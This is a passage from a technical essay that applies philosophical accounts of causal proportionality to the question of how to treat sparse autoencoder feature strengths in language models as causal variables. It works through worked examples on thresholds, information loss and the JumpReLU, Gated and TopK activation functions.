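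### Testing a feature at only two strengths

The scarlet/cyan objection described earlier comes from Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). It was aimed at a formula from Woodward (2010), which favours cause variables that convey accurate information about when each outcome occurs, with no two values leading to the same outcome. Scarlet/cyan satisfies the formula as well as red/non-red does.

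Franklin-Hall also describes a pigeon that begins to peck when someone places a 30-gram weight on its back. The lightest weight that would make it peck is 20 grams. The contrast "30 grams rather than 10" exactly matches the two outcomes, pecking and not pecking, and so does "20 grams or more rather than less". Like the first contrast, the variable {0, 6} for feature strength uses two specific values.

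Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the red explanation gives more information than the scarlet/cyan one. If every non-red colour would have prevented the peck, then cyan would have. The red explanation therefore includes everything in the scarlet/cyan one, and also covers what would have happened with crimson and green. Fang and Zhang's definition of "coarser", described earlier, leads to the same conclusion.

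Woodward grants that his old formula allowed the scarlet/cyan claim. He now distinguishes two faults in causal claims, *falsity* (asserting a dependence that doesn't exist) and *omission* (leaving out one that does). The scarlet/cyan claim has only the second fault. He now requires that, other things being equal, we prefer claims that more fully represent what the effect depends on.

Woodward applies this requirement only to explanations that someone can produce, and this restriction matters for neural networks. Suppose an experimenter finds that "Paris" has a probability of 0.10 at strength 0 and 0.80 at strength 6. Those two results fit a sudden jump at 4, a jump at 1, or a gradual rise equally well. The experimenter can replace the pair {0, 6} with "above 4" only after someone has tested the strengths in between. Until then, the experimenter's causal claim is true but leaves out a lot,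 and there is no evidence that the proportional variable is binary.

Franklin-Hall anticipated the demand for completeness and argued that it goes too far. The demand seems to favour a longer version of the "red food or tickled" cause: "red target, food, tickling or electrical stimulation of the brain, as against none of these". This variable covers more possibilities than red/non-red but gives very little information about what actually happened. Franklin-Hall calls the result "explanatory hypoxia".

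Preferring causal relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions does not rule out all such variables. It does count against the long list, which fails more easily than "red" alone because pecking at red requires light, for example, and each of the other routes has requirements of its own. But Franklin-Hall points out that one can write these requirements into the variable, so that it equals 1 in exactly those complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. This variable never fails, but it explains almost nothing. Similarly, a variable that equals 1 whenever a network's whole activation vector at some layer leads to "Paris" predicts the answer perfectly, because its definition already includes the answer.

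Blanchard's comparison of information gives a different result here. Suppose a model answers "Paris" if its France feature is above 4 or its Eiffel Tower feature is above 2, and on some input their strengths are 6 and 0. Lowering the France feature alone to 4 or below would have changed the answer. We can't learn this from the lumped cause, "at least one of the two was above its cut-off", because an intervention that makes that statement false has to control both features. The lumped cause gains some information and loses some, so it isn't simply better.

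Woodward would keep the two features as separate variables because an experimenter can set each independently and can block one causal route without blocking the other. For example, a blindfold stops Sophie from pecking at red things but not from pecking when tickled. The same reasoning counts against the whole-vector variable, which combines thousands of numbers that an experimenter can change one at a time.

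*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a companion to the survey of theories mentioned earlier, argues that neither reply is complete. Woodward's reply needs a precise account of what makes two pathways distinct. Blanchard's may count many ordinary causes as disjunctive (lists of alternatives joined by "or") unless it adds an account of what unifies a cause.

### When merged strengths lie far apart

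A list of alternatives can also arise within a single variable. In a 2012 example from Shapiro and Sober, a real-valued variable X determines another, Y, and Y = 6 only when X is 3 or 22. Suppose X is 3. If proportionality were a condition on all causes, X = 3 would be too specific to have caused Y = 6, because X = 22 would also have given Y = 6. The cause would have to be "X was 3 or 22". Shapiro and Sober find it absurd to deny that X = 3 was the cause.

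Woodward agrees, and his revised requirement now allows two values of a cause to have the same effect. The function from X to Y describes the dependence fully, and it isn't a flaw if two values of X sometimes give the same value of Y. Blanchard also finds it implausible that "because X was 3" is a worse explanation than "because X was 3 or 22". But he isn't entirely convinced that this should make us stop preferring "red" to a variable with a value for every shade.

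The rise-and-fall response described earlier, which is high only between strengths of 2 and 6, has the same structure, because strengths of 1 and 8 share a class. The replies about tickling don't help here. A feature can't have strengths of 1 and 8 at once, so these are alternative values of one variable rather than independent causes lumped together.

Putting the thresholds in the law avoids the difficulty of having to claim that the effect was unlikely because the strength was "below 2 or above 6". The cause is that the strength was 8, and the law is that strengths between 2 and 6 raise the probability of the effect.

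Those who want the threshold in the cause need some way to exclude scattered classes, or a reason to accept them. *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims* (McDonald 2020) defends the strict view that causation is essentially proportional, and answers the objection about disjunctive causes with two rules for selecting variables. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes several other approaches. One is to weigh proportionality against naturalness, as Yablo did, but naturalness may be the wrong criterion. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and at yellow, and physicists discover a microscopic structure common to all red and yellow objects. If the pigeon's eye doesn't respond to that structure, the discovery hardly makes "red or yellow" a better explanation of the pecking.

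Another approach calls for *cohesion*, meaning that the cases under one value should resemble each other. A simple version requires the cases to form a connected region, in which one can move between any two points without leaving the region. "Above 4" is connected, while "below 2 or above 6" is not. Banning all disconnected regions may be too strict, since the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued that some causes are disjunctive. Cohesion would then be one merit to weigh among others.

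Michael Strevens, another philosopher, applies cohesion to the process that leads from cause to effect, which experimenters can investigate in a network. For example, the feature may have too little influence below 2 to matter, while above 6 it may activate a later component that suppresses the effect. Disabling that component would then change the response at 8 but not at 1. Treating the component's activity as a separate effect would also split the class, as in the table of components above. There, B alone would merge strengths of 3 or less with strengths above 7, but A separates them.

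### Threshold events

Some researchers deliberately put a threshold in the cause, even where the effect has no jump. In *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, Haghighat and Janzing (2026) want to explain unusual events, such as failures in technical systems, by a short chain of causes. They replace each continuous variable X with the yes-or-no event X ≥ x, where x is the observed value. The threshold is therefore the value that occurred, not the point where the response changes. For Hitchcock's picture, the method would give "it weighed 32 pounds or more", not "it weighed more than 20".

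One reason to make the threshold part of the cause is that people explain things by saying that y was large because x was large. Haghighat and Janzing also regard such claims as more robust than claims about an exact value. A claim about X ≥ x concerns what typical values from x upwards do, so it is more general and easier to prove wrong. Such a claim makes most sense if larger values of the cause never make a large effect less likely. Where the effect rises and falls as X increases, as in Y = sin(X) + noise, they would first replace X with sin(X) and say that y was large because sin(x) was large.

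They measure how well one event explains another with a score:

1 − log P(effect | do(cause)) / log P(effect)

Suppose a failure normally has a probability of 0.001, and forcing the cause to occur raises it to 0.5. The score is then about 0.90, where 1 means the cause makes the failure certain and 0 means it makes no difference. The score does not directly measure whether the failure would have happened without the cause, but the rarity of the failure makes up for this. If the cause is unconfounded and never lowers the chance of failure, their formula implies a probability of at least 0.998 that this failure would not have occurred without it.

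Haghighat and Janzing acknowledge that interventions on threshold events are ill-defined, because many values of X turn the event off. Setting X just below the threshold x will hardly change the effect, but setting X to an ordinary value may change the effect a great deal. They solve this by drawing X at random from the values it normally takes when the event is off, to turn the event off, or when it is on, to turn it on.

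The effect of a threshold event then has a definite probability, but it depends on how common each strength is. On the logistic curve used earlier, P(yes) is 0.73 at strength 5 and 0.98 at strength 8. Suppose that, among texts with strengths above 4, nine in ten have strength 5 and the rest have strength 8. Turning "above 4" on gives a probability of about 0.76. If the proportions are reversed, it gives about 0.96, even though the network is the same. The law for the exact strength holds for both collections of text, and Hitchcock valued this portability.

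Thresholds can also distort a chain of causes. Suppose the strength of one feature affects the strength of a second, and only the second affects the answer directly. Once we know the exact strength of the second feature, we learn nothing more about the answer from the first. But if we know only that the second is above 4, a high value of the first makes the second more likely to be 8 than 5, which raises the probability of "yes". A researcher who overlooked this effect might conclude that the first feature also acts on the answer directly. Haghighat and Janzing note that converting variables to yes-or-no events can destroy independence in this way. They accept such losses to get explanations that people can put into words, and they define a measure of how far the simplified chain departs from the original.

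## How much difference in the effect may be ignored?

The strict rule merges two strengths only if they give the effect exactly the same probabilities, and in practice two causes rarely do. Gebharter and Eronen (2023) make this point about mental and neural states in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*. Suppose a mental state causes another with probability 0.70 when one brain state underlies it, and 0.69 when a different one does. The mental state then fails to screen off the brain states from the effect. Even if both probabilities were 0.70, a third factor could shift one of them slightly, and Gebharter and Eronen expect this to happen often in a system as complex as the brain.

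A language model computes the probability of "Paris" from sums to which many features contribute, so raising one feature's strength from 6.02 to 6.03 will usually change that probability very slightly. If two strengths count as the same value only when their effects are identical, every strength above zero will usually be a separate value. Inputs on which the feature is off still share a value, because their strength is exactly 0. Anyone who wants a variable with only two or five values must therefore choose a coarser effect, such as which answer is more likely, or decide how large a difference in the effect to ignore.

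### Kinney and Lombrozo against Woodward

A compression is *lossless* if one can recover all the original information from it, and *lossy* otherwise. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that people's causal generalisations are often lossy, and defend the practice. "Smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out how much and how long someone smokes and how much tar the cigarettes contain, all of which affect the risk. In their main example, smoking twenty Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking twenty cigarettes of another brand. Woodward prefers causal claims that represent more of what the effect depends on, so his version of proportionality favours a variable that distinguishes the brands. But a person who wants to avoid lung cancer has no use for the distinction, because they should not smoke at all.

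Woodward values proportionality because detailed causal knowledge helps people manipulate and control things. Kinney and Lombrozo reply that some details don't help with anything a given person wants to control. They consider leaving proportionality unchanged and trading it off against simplicity, but doubt that Woodward would accept this, because he treats this kind of simplicity as a feature of the description only. They would rather amend proportionality to tolerate some loss, and they doubt that anyone can set the amount without considering people's goals. In his book, Woodward rejects that dependence on personal interests. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that interventionists generally share this attitude, justifying their theory by the usefulness of causal information but keeping pragmatic factors out of the theory itself.

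Woodward replies that describing a dilute gas by its temperature and pressure, as in his earlier example, loses practically nothing that matters to its other large-scale properties, because large exceptions have probability zero. This can be justified without appealing to anyone's interests. But he grants that the cigarette example involves a real loss, and that people often accept such losses for the sake of other merits. Anyone reasoning about causes would value some of these merits, such as applying to many situations. Others depend on a particular person's limits, such as how hard it is for them to collect or remember information.

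Woodward doubts, however, that there is one correct rate for trading detail against these other merits. He adds that if people's rates vary widely, merely saying that they maximise some utility function "doesn't seem to me to take us very far".

A network feature can resemble either of his cases. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9000 at one strength above 4 and 0.9003 at another, merging the two strengths is much like replacing the molecules with a temperature. If the probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, a two-valued variable discards differences that somebody might well need, and the choice is more like choosing between brands of cigarette.

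### A tolerance on the effect

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define how far a coarse causal model may depart from a detailed one. There are two ways to get from a detailed intervention to a coarse result:

- Carry out the intervention in the detailed model, then translate the outcome into coarse terms.
- Translate the intervention into coarse terms, then let the coarse model predict the outcome.

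If both routes always lead to the same result, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. If the results never differ by more than a number α, it is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α.

On the logistic curve used earlier, P(yes) is 0.73 at strength 5 and 0.98 at strength 8. A coarse model that predicts 0.75 for every strength above 4 and 0.25 for every other strength is off by 0.02 at strength 5 and by 0.23 at strength 8. Its error never exceeds 0.25, so the model is acceptable if α is 0.25 but not if α is 0.1.

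A limit on the worst error may be too demanding, because a rare strength can determine it. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define versions that use the average error or the probability of a serious error. One version accounts for how people usually carry out a coarse intervention. People don't normally set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Similarly, if nine in ten texts with strengths above 4 have strength 5 and the rest have strength 8, the coarse model's average error on these texts is about 0.04. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 0.21. Whether the binary variable is good enough therefore depends on the texts as well as the network.

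The answer also depends on how one measures a difference. Beckers and colleagues leave the measure open because researchers studying the same system may care about different things. A rise in the probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.51 is as large as a rise from 0.98 to 0.99, but the second rise halves the chance of a wrong answer. On the log-odds scale the first rise is about 0.04 and the second about 0.70, so a researcher who worries about rare failures might set the tolerance on that scale.

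### Why a tolerance gives no unique variable

If strengths a and b have exactly the same effect, and so do b and c, then a and c do too, so exact equality sorts strengths into classes. Near-equality does not carry over from one pair to the next in this way. Suppose that strengths run from 0 to 1, the effect equals the strength, and two strengths may share a value only if their effects differ by at most 0.3. Then 0.1 may share a value with 0.3, and 0.3 with 0.5, but 0.1 may not share one with 0.5.

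At least four values are needed, since three ranges of width 0.3 would cover only 0.9 of the scale. But there are many ways to place the cuts:

| Cuts at | Widths of the four ranges | Do 0.28 and 0.35 share a value? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | yes |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | no |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | yes |

All three variables respect the tolerance, and none is a coarser version of another. The first cut can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, provided the other cuts are adjusted to fit. So there is no unique proportional variable here, and no fact about where a "weak" activation ends. Preferring the smallest average error could break the tie, and would favour equal widths if all strengths are equally common, but that is an additional requirement. Sorting the effect into fixed bins beforehand, as Huang and colleagues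 do, also gives a unique answer, but it makes the arbitrary cuts in the effect instead, so 0.299 and 0.301 may fall into different bins.

The ambiguity disappears if the effects form well-separated clusters. For example, the probabilities might form a slightly uneven staircase, lying between 0.09 and 0.11 on the first stair, between 0.38 and 0.42 on the second, and between 0.88 and 0.92 on the third. Any tolerance of at least 0.04 but less than 0.27 then gives the same three values, so two researchers can disagree considerably about how much difference matters and still arrive at the same ordinal variable. If the probabilities rose in a straight line instead, that much disagreement would lead them to different variables.

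### Measuring the loss in bits

Another approach measures how much an intervention on the cause tells us about the effect. The unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *entropy* of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value in bits. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the effect E from learning to which value someone has set the cause C:

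I(C; E) = sum over all c and e of q(c) · p(e | do(c)) · log₂[p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

Here q(c) is how often the cause is set to c, and p(e) is the resulting overall probability of e. Kinney and Lombrozo define the information lost by using a coarser variable as the original cause's mutual information with the effect minus the coarser variable's.

Suppose a feature has strength 3, 5 or 8 equally often. On the logistic curve, P(yes) is then 0.27, 0.73 or 0.98. Knowing the strength gives 0.32 bits of information about the model's sampled answer. Merging 5 with 8 loses 0.07 bits, while merging 3 with 5 loses 0.11.

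Merging strengths into ranges can never increase the mutual information with the effect, because the exact strength already determines the range. The range is equally informative only when all the strengths within each range give the effect the same probabilities, which is what the strict rule requires. Mutual information alone is therefore never a reason to prefer a coarser variable to the exact strength.

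Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017), in *Comparing Causes*, therefore also penalise needless distinctions. As Gebharter and Eronen summarise the proposal, the best cause maximises mutual information with the effect and also minimises the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known. If maximising mutual information has priority, though, the result for a finite variable is again the strict rule, because values of the cause may be merged only when this loses no information about the effect.

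Gebharter and Eronen combine the two aims in a single number, which they call PROP. It divides the mutual information by the joint entropy of cause and effect, roughly the number of bits needed to record both. (It is the complement of a measure that Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, had proposed.) PROP can favour a coarser variable even when merging loses information. In one of their examples the cause has four equally likely values, which give the effect probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The coarse version merges the first two values and the last two:

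| | Four values | Two values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes | 0.195 | 0.158 |
| PROP | 0.069 | 0.085 |

The coarse cause is more proportional by this measure but less informative. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to which cause explains better, if explaining better means answering more questions about what would have happened otherwise.

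PROP also behaves oddly when applied to feature strengths. A cause can provide at most one bit of information about a yes-or-no effect. Dividing the strength into ever narrower ranges makes the joint entropy grow without limit, so PROP falls towards zero even if every new division adds some information. Some coarse variable will therefore always score higher than a sufficiently fine one. This ranking comes from how the formula weighs detail against information, and nothing in the network supports that weighting.

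### What people accept

When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote their commentary on Woodward, they knew of no experiments that directly tested whether people compress causal generalisations in ways that lose information, but they later ran some. In the first experiment of their paper *Building compressed causal models of the world*, 450 people each read about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. In the insect story, larvae sometimes developed blue wings. In one version, 70% of larvae in warm, dry tanks developed them, compared with 1% in cold tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks was 70%, 85% or 98%. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various causal claims in a summary of the results. The other two stories followed the same pattern, and the average ratings cover all three.

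When the warm tanks all gave 70%, the short claim "warm" lost no information, and participants rated it higher than "warm, humid". At 85% the short claim lost 0.01 bits, and the two ratings did not differ significantly. At 98% it lost 0.06 bits, and participants favoured the detailed claim. The share who strictly preferred the short claim fell from 36% to 21% to 10%. Participants disagreed even when the loss was the same, which fits Woodward's doubt that everyone makes the trade-off at the same rate.

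Another experiment used continuous quantities, which are a closer parallel to feature strength. In its insect story, the quantity was tank temperature. When insects had blue wings 70% of the time in both moderate bands (25–49 and 50–74 degrees) and 1% of the time at the extremes, participants preferred to cite a "moderate-temperature tank". When the rate in the warmer moderate band was 98%, they preferred to cite that band alone.

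### A straight-line effect

Mutual information breaks down when a continuous cause fixes a continuous effect exactly. Let the strength be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let the effect equal the strength, with no noise. Learning which half the strength is in gives one bit about the effect. Learning which quarter gives two bits, and learning which of k equal ranges gives log₂ k. There is no end to this, so the exact strength gives infinitely many bits. Every variable with finitely many values then loses an infinite amount, whether it has two values or two million. (A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, which keeps the figure finite but makes it depend on the number format.)

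Two simple remedies are to sort the effect into bins or to add noise to it. With ten bins, no cause can provide more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the effect is instead the strength plus a random error spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the exact strength provides 3.39 bits. With an error a tenth as wide, it provides 6.65 bits. The total therefore depends on how finely someone chooses to measure the effect.

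*Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, avoids the problem. Strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. Within a range of width 1/k the variance is 1/(12k²), which is 1/k² of the total. If we predict the effect from the middle of the range, that share is lost and 1 − 1/k² is preserved. The next table compares this with the information preserved when the effect has the wider of the two errors:

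| Equal ranges | Bits needed to record the range | Variance of the noiseless effect preserved | Bits preserved about the noisy effect, out of 3.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 89% | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 94% | 1.78 |
| 8 | 3 | 98.4% | 2.50 |

Even when the response is a straight line, two ranges preserve three quarters of the variance but only about 27% of the information, so whether a binary variable captures most of the effect depends on the measure. Variance squares the errors, so small ones hardly count, whereas with the information measure each halving of the ranges adds nearly another bit until they are about as narrow as the noise.

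The variance a single cut preserves also depends on how steep the response is. For strengths spread evenly from 0 to 8, a cut at 4 preserves about 85% of the variance in P(yes) on the logistic curve, about 95% if the curve is four times as steep, and all of it if the response is a sudden step. Under the strict rule, both curves count as fully continuous and only the step counts as binary, but the share of variance preserved rises gradually as the curve steepens. Real feature strengths are not spread evenly, so the loss from cutting them into levels can differ from these figures.

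Losses like these are objective once someone has fixed the measure and how common each strength is. Woodward could accept all of these values, but he disagrees with Kinney and Lombrozo about who or what decides which loss is acceptable.

### What the lost information is worth

Kinney's answer is to look at the decision that the information is for. Kinney (2018), in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, proposes to choose the level of detail by how much a particular person, facing a particular decision, would pay for the information. The *value of information* is the average payoff of the best action after seeing the information, minus the payoff of the best action without it. Kinney and Lombrozo write it as

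VOI(O) = sum over all o of p(o) · max over a of E(u | a; o) − max over a of E(u | a)

where o is what the person observes, a is an action and E(u) is its expected payoff. The value lost by a coarser observation is the VOI of the fine one minus the VOI of the coarse one.

Suppose someone sees whether the earlier feature has strength 3, 5 or 8 and must bet on the answer the model will print. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The best bet is "no" at 3 and "yes" at 5 and 8, so merging 5 with 8 doesn't reduce the expected winnings. If the person can also decline to bet and receive 0.8 for certain, the best choice is to decline at 3 and 5, where a bet pays only 0.73 on average, and to bet "yes" at 8.

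| Merged strengths | Bits lost | Payoff lost if the person must bet | Payoff lost if the person may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with 8 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 with 5 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each decision calls for a binary variable, but the cut falls between 3 and 5 for the first and between 5 and 8 for the second, even though the network and the effect are the same. The number of bits lost doesn't predict which merging is harmless, because a small loss can affect a decision that a larger loss would not.

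Kinney and Lombrozo prove that the value lost equals the number of bits lost in one special case. In that case, the person's only goal is to predict the probabilities of the effect, and the payoff for an outcome e is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability they predicted for e to e's overall probability. Measuring loss in bits therefore amounts to assuming this goal and payoff. This weakens the contrast Woodward wants between objective and personal standards, though many people share the goal of prediction.

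People's judgments also depend on the decision they face. In another experiment, participants chose headache medicines or employee training programmes that had to work for a required percentage of people. In the medicine version, one ingredient came in two types: the first worked for 85% or 98% of patients, depending on the version, and the second for 70%. When the requirement was 50%, participants would stock both types, and they rated "the ingredient reduces headaches" about as highly as the more detailed claim about the better type. When the requirement was 80%, they clearly preferred the more detailed claim. The researchers excluded more than half of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but found similar patterns when they included everyone.

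Tying the variable to a decision can also make it too coarse. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and David Watson consider someone choosing whether to smoke Marlboros, another brand or nothing. The brands have slightly different effects on lifespan, so the strict rule gives them different values. Kinney and Watson instead give the value 1 to every option with the highest expected payoff and 0 to all the others. Not smoking has the highest expected payoff, about 1947 on their scale, so both brands get 0 even though their payoffs differ, at about 1772 and 1729.

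This rule never produces more than two values, whatever the response looks like. Suppose an engineer can set a feature anywhere from 0 to 8, and a higher probability of "yes" is always better. The best setting is 8, so the rule merges 7.9 with 0, although P(yes) is 0.98 at 7.9 and 0.02 at 0. Two values are enough for an engineer who can always choose 8. But if side effects later rule out settings above 7, the variable doesn't help the engineer choose among the rest.

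## What does a JumpReLU threshold do to a causal variable?

A sparse autoencoder's activation function turns low scores (pre-activations) into zeros, so a feature's activation no longer distinguishes between them. Anyone who tests whether the feature's exact strength makes a difference therefore starts with a variable that already lacks some distinctions. Which distinctions are missing depends on the activation function and on how heavily training penalised active features.

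### Why ReLU gets either the zeros or the strengths wrong

The ReLU in a basic SAE removes only negative scores. Feature directions overlap, so other active features raise or lower the France feature's score. A text that has nothing to do with France can therefore easily get a small positive score, which the ReLU keeps.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a feature is present in half of all inputs. Its scores are centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent, and on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 marks the feature as active on half of the inputs that lack it.

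Training can remove most of these false positives by subtracting 1 from every score before the ReLU. Only about 16% of the inputs that lack the feature then still activate it, but a score of 2 becomes a strength of 1. Doubling all the strengths restores the 2, but it turns a score of 1.5 into 1 and a score of 2.5 into 3. A ReLU measures a feature's strength from the score at which the feature switches on, so raising that threshold also lowers the strengths.

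JumpReLU separates them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with this function, which is

JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

where z is the score, θ is a positive threshold that training sets for each feature, and H is the step function, which equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A score above θ passes through unchanged, and a score below θ becomes zero. With θ = 1:

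| Score | ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 1 | The same, doubled | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Basic SAEs also understate strengths because their training penalizes the sum of all strengths. Suppose a feature's true strength is z and the SAE outputs f. The loss is then (z − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = z − λ/2, so with λ = 1 a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.5. This effect is called *shrinkage*. At one layer of Google's Gemma 7B, the reconstructions from a ReLU SAE with about ten active features per token (a word or piece of a word) had to be scaled up by 29% to best fit the activations. Reconstructions from a Gated SAE with about as many active features needed almost no scaling.

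### A gate joined to a magnitude

The output of a JumpReLU is either zero or some number above θ. With θ = 1, raising the input from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by 1.01, while raising it from 1.01 to 1.03 adds only 0.02. The output can take different values above 1, such as 1.5 and 2.5, so the variable isn't binary. But it never takes a value between 0 and 1, so it isn't simply continuous either.

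The proportional variable for the strength is the same kind of hybrid as with a ReLU, except that the "off" class now also includes weak positive scores, up to θ. Describing a strength in full takes an on/off *gate* and, if the gate is on, a *magnitude*. (Some SAEs keep only the gate.)

Gated SAEs, which came a few months before the JumpReLU version, use one calculation to determine whether a feature is on and another to determine how strong it is, and the encoder multiplies the results. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate calculation, so it doesn't shrink the magnitudes.

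In practice, a Gated SAE calculates gate and magnitude using the same direction, and the two calculations differ only in scale and offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that such an encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU. One number then fixes both gate and magnitude, so if the threshold θ is 1, an open gate with a magnitude of 0.5 can't occur. Gate and magnitude therefore fail Woodward's test for distinct variables, which requires every combination of values to be possible. They would pass if the calculations were entirely separate, because a closed gate could then go with any magnitude. A causal diagram should show them as parts of one variable, not as two causes.

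An experimenter can still overwrite the strength with 0.5, even though the SAE never produces that value. Anyone applying proportionality therefore has to decide first whether to count 0.5 among the possible values.

### When features compete

A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it has no fixed threshold. Suppose k is 2 and the France feature scores 1.2. If the two highest scores among the other features are 3.0 and 0.9, France is on with a strength of 1.2. If they are 3.0 and 1.5, France is off, although its own score hasn't changed. A JumpReLU with θ = 1 would keep France on in both cases.

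A TopK feature has no single response function from score to strength, which matters for the choice of variable. On any one input, the feature's strength jumps at a cut-off, but that cut-off depends on the other features' scores. Across many inputs, the chance that the feature is on rises gradually with its score. A feature can also switch off because an unrelated one got stronger.

In a TopK SAE, the last feature kept can score almost the same as the first one dropped. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a TopK SAE that keeps 256 of 2,048 features in a small one-layer language model, and found a median gap of 0.0001 between those two scores. They also trained SAEs that add random noise to the scores before selection, and ran the same token through each SAE twice. At the lowest noise level, features active in both runs made up 29% of those active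 in either run with TopK, and 71% with JumpReLU. Chance would give about 7%. In that model, at least, we can infer less about a feature's own score from its being on in a TopK SAE than in a JumpReLU SAE.

During training, BatchTopK keeps the highest feature scores across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can have more active features than another. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates from the scores kept during training. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every feature.

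All of these functions are in current use, and JumpReLU is used very widely. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large open collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses it. So do *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies alongside Gemma Scope 2.

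Researchers also use these functions in *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of an MLP, one of the network's processing blocks, instead of rebuilding its own input. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for transcoders that span several layers, uses JumpReLU, as does *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) for image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses TopK for image models, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it by default for language models.

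### How training sets the threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs with the loss of a basic SAE, except that the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths:

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · (number of active features)

An active feature costs λ whether its strength is 0.3 or 30, so this penalty gives no reason to shrink strengths.

The difficulty is that training works by nudging each parameter and following the slope of the loss, and this loss is flat in θ. If θ moves from 1 to 1.0001, nothing changes on a typical input because its score doesn't lie between those two numbers. Over a large collection of inputs, however, a few scores do lie there, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Its slope is

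(average error saved by the feature when its score is θ − λ) × (how common such scores are)

To estimate this slope, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a *straight-through estimator*, which replaces the infinitely steep step with a made-up slope inside a narrow window around θ when computing the adjustments. Only inputs with scores in this window affect the threshold. In their experiments, the window is 0.001 wide, on a scale where activation vectors have an average squared length of 1. If the feature reduces reconstruction error by less than λ on inputs in the window, training raises θ, and if it reduces the error by more, training lowers θ. The threshold settles where a feature that barely clears it reduces the error by λ on average.

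The simplest case shows what this means. Let a feature have a direction of length 1 that overlaps with no other, and let the encoder measure its strength z exactly. Keeping the feature rebuilds its part of the activation perfectly and costs λ. Dropping it costs nothing in sparsity but leaves an error of length z, which adds z² to the loss. Keeping it is cheaper when z² is greater than λ, so the best threshold is

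θ = √λ

| Score z | Cost of dropping (z²) | λ = 0.04, so θ = 0.20 | λ = 0.08, so θ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | off | off |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | on | off |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | on | on |

A score of 0.25 counts as "on" in one SAE and "off" in the other, though both describe the same network processing the same text. The SAEs differ only in how heavily a researcher penalized active features during training.

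*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives a general version, in which the activation function depends on how sparsity is enforced. A penalty on the sum of strengths gives a ReLU that subtracts a constant, a penalty on the number of active features gives JumpReLU, and a cap on that number gives TopK. The paper's JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) because its loss halves the squared error.

Real features overlap, which changes the threshold. Suppose a Paris feature is also active and has already added some of the France direction to the reconstruction. The encoder gives France a score of z, but the reconstruction is missing only an amount r of that direction. Keeping France leaves an error of (r − z)² and dropping it leaves r², so keeping it reduces the error by 2rz − z². If r is three quarters of z, the reduction is only half of z², and the threshold rises from √λ to √(2λ). At λ = 0.04 that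 is a rise from 0.2 to 0.28, so adding a Paris feature to the dictionary can raise the threshold for France as much as doubling λ would.

McDougall and colleagues use a newer training method that penalises the squared distance from a target number of active features, so the penalty for one more feature depends on how many are already active. It also penalises features that are active too often. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, they released SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features. Someone who wants to know whether a feature was "on" at one of these layers must first pick a target.

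### The gap between an SAE threshold and a causal boundary

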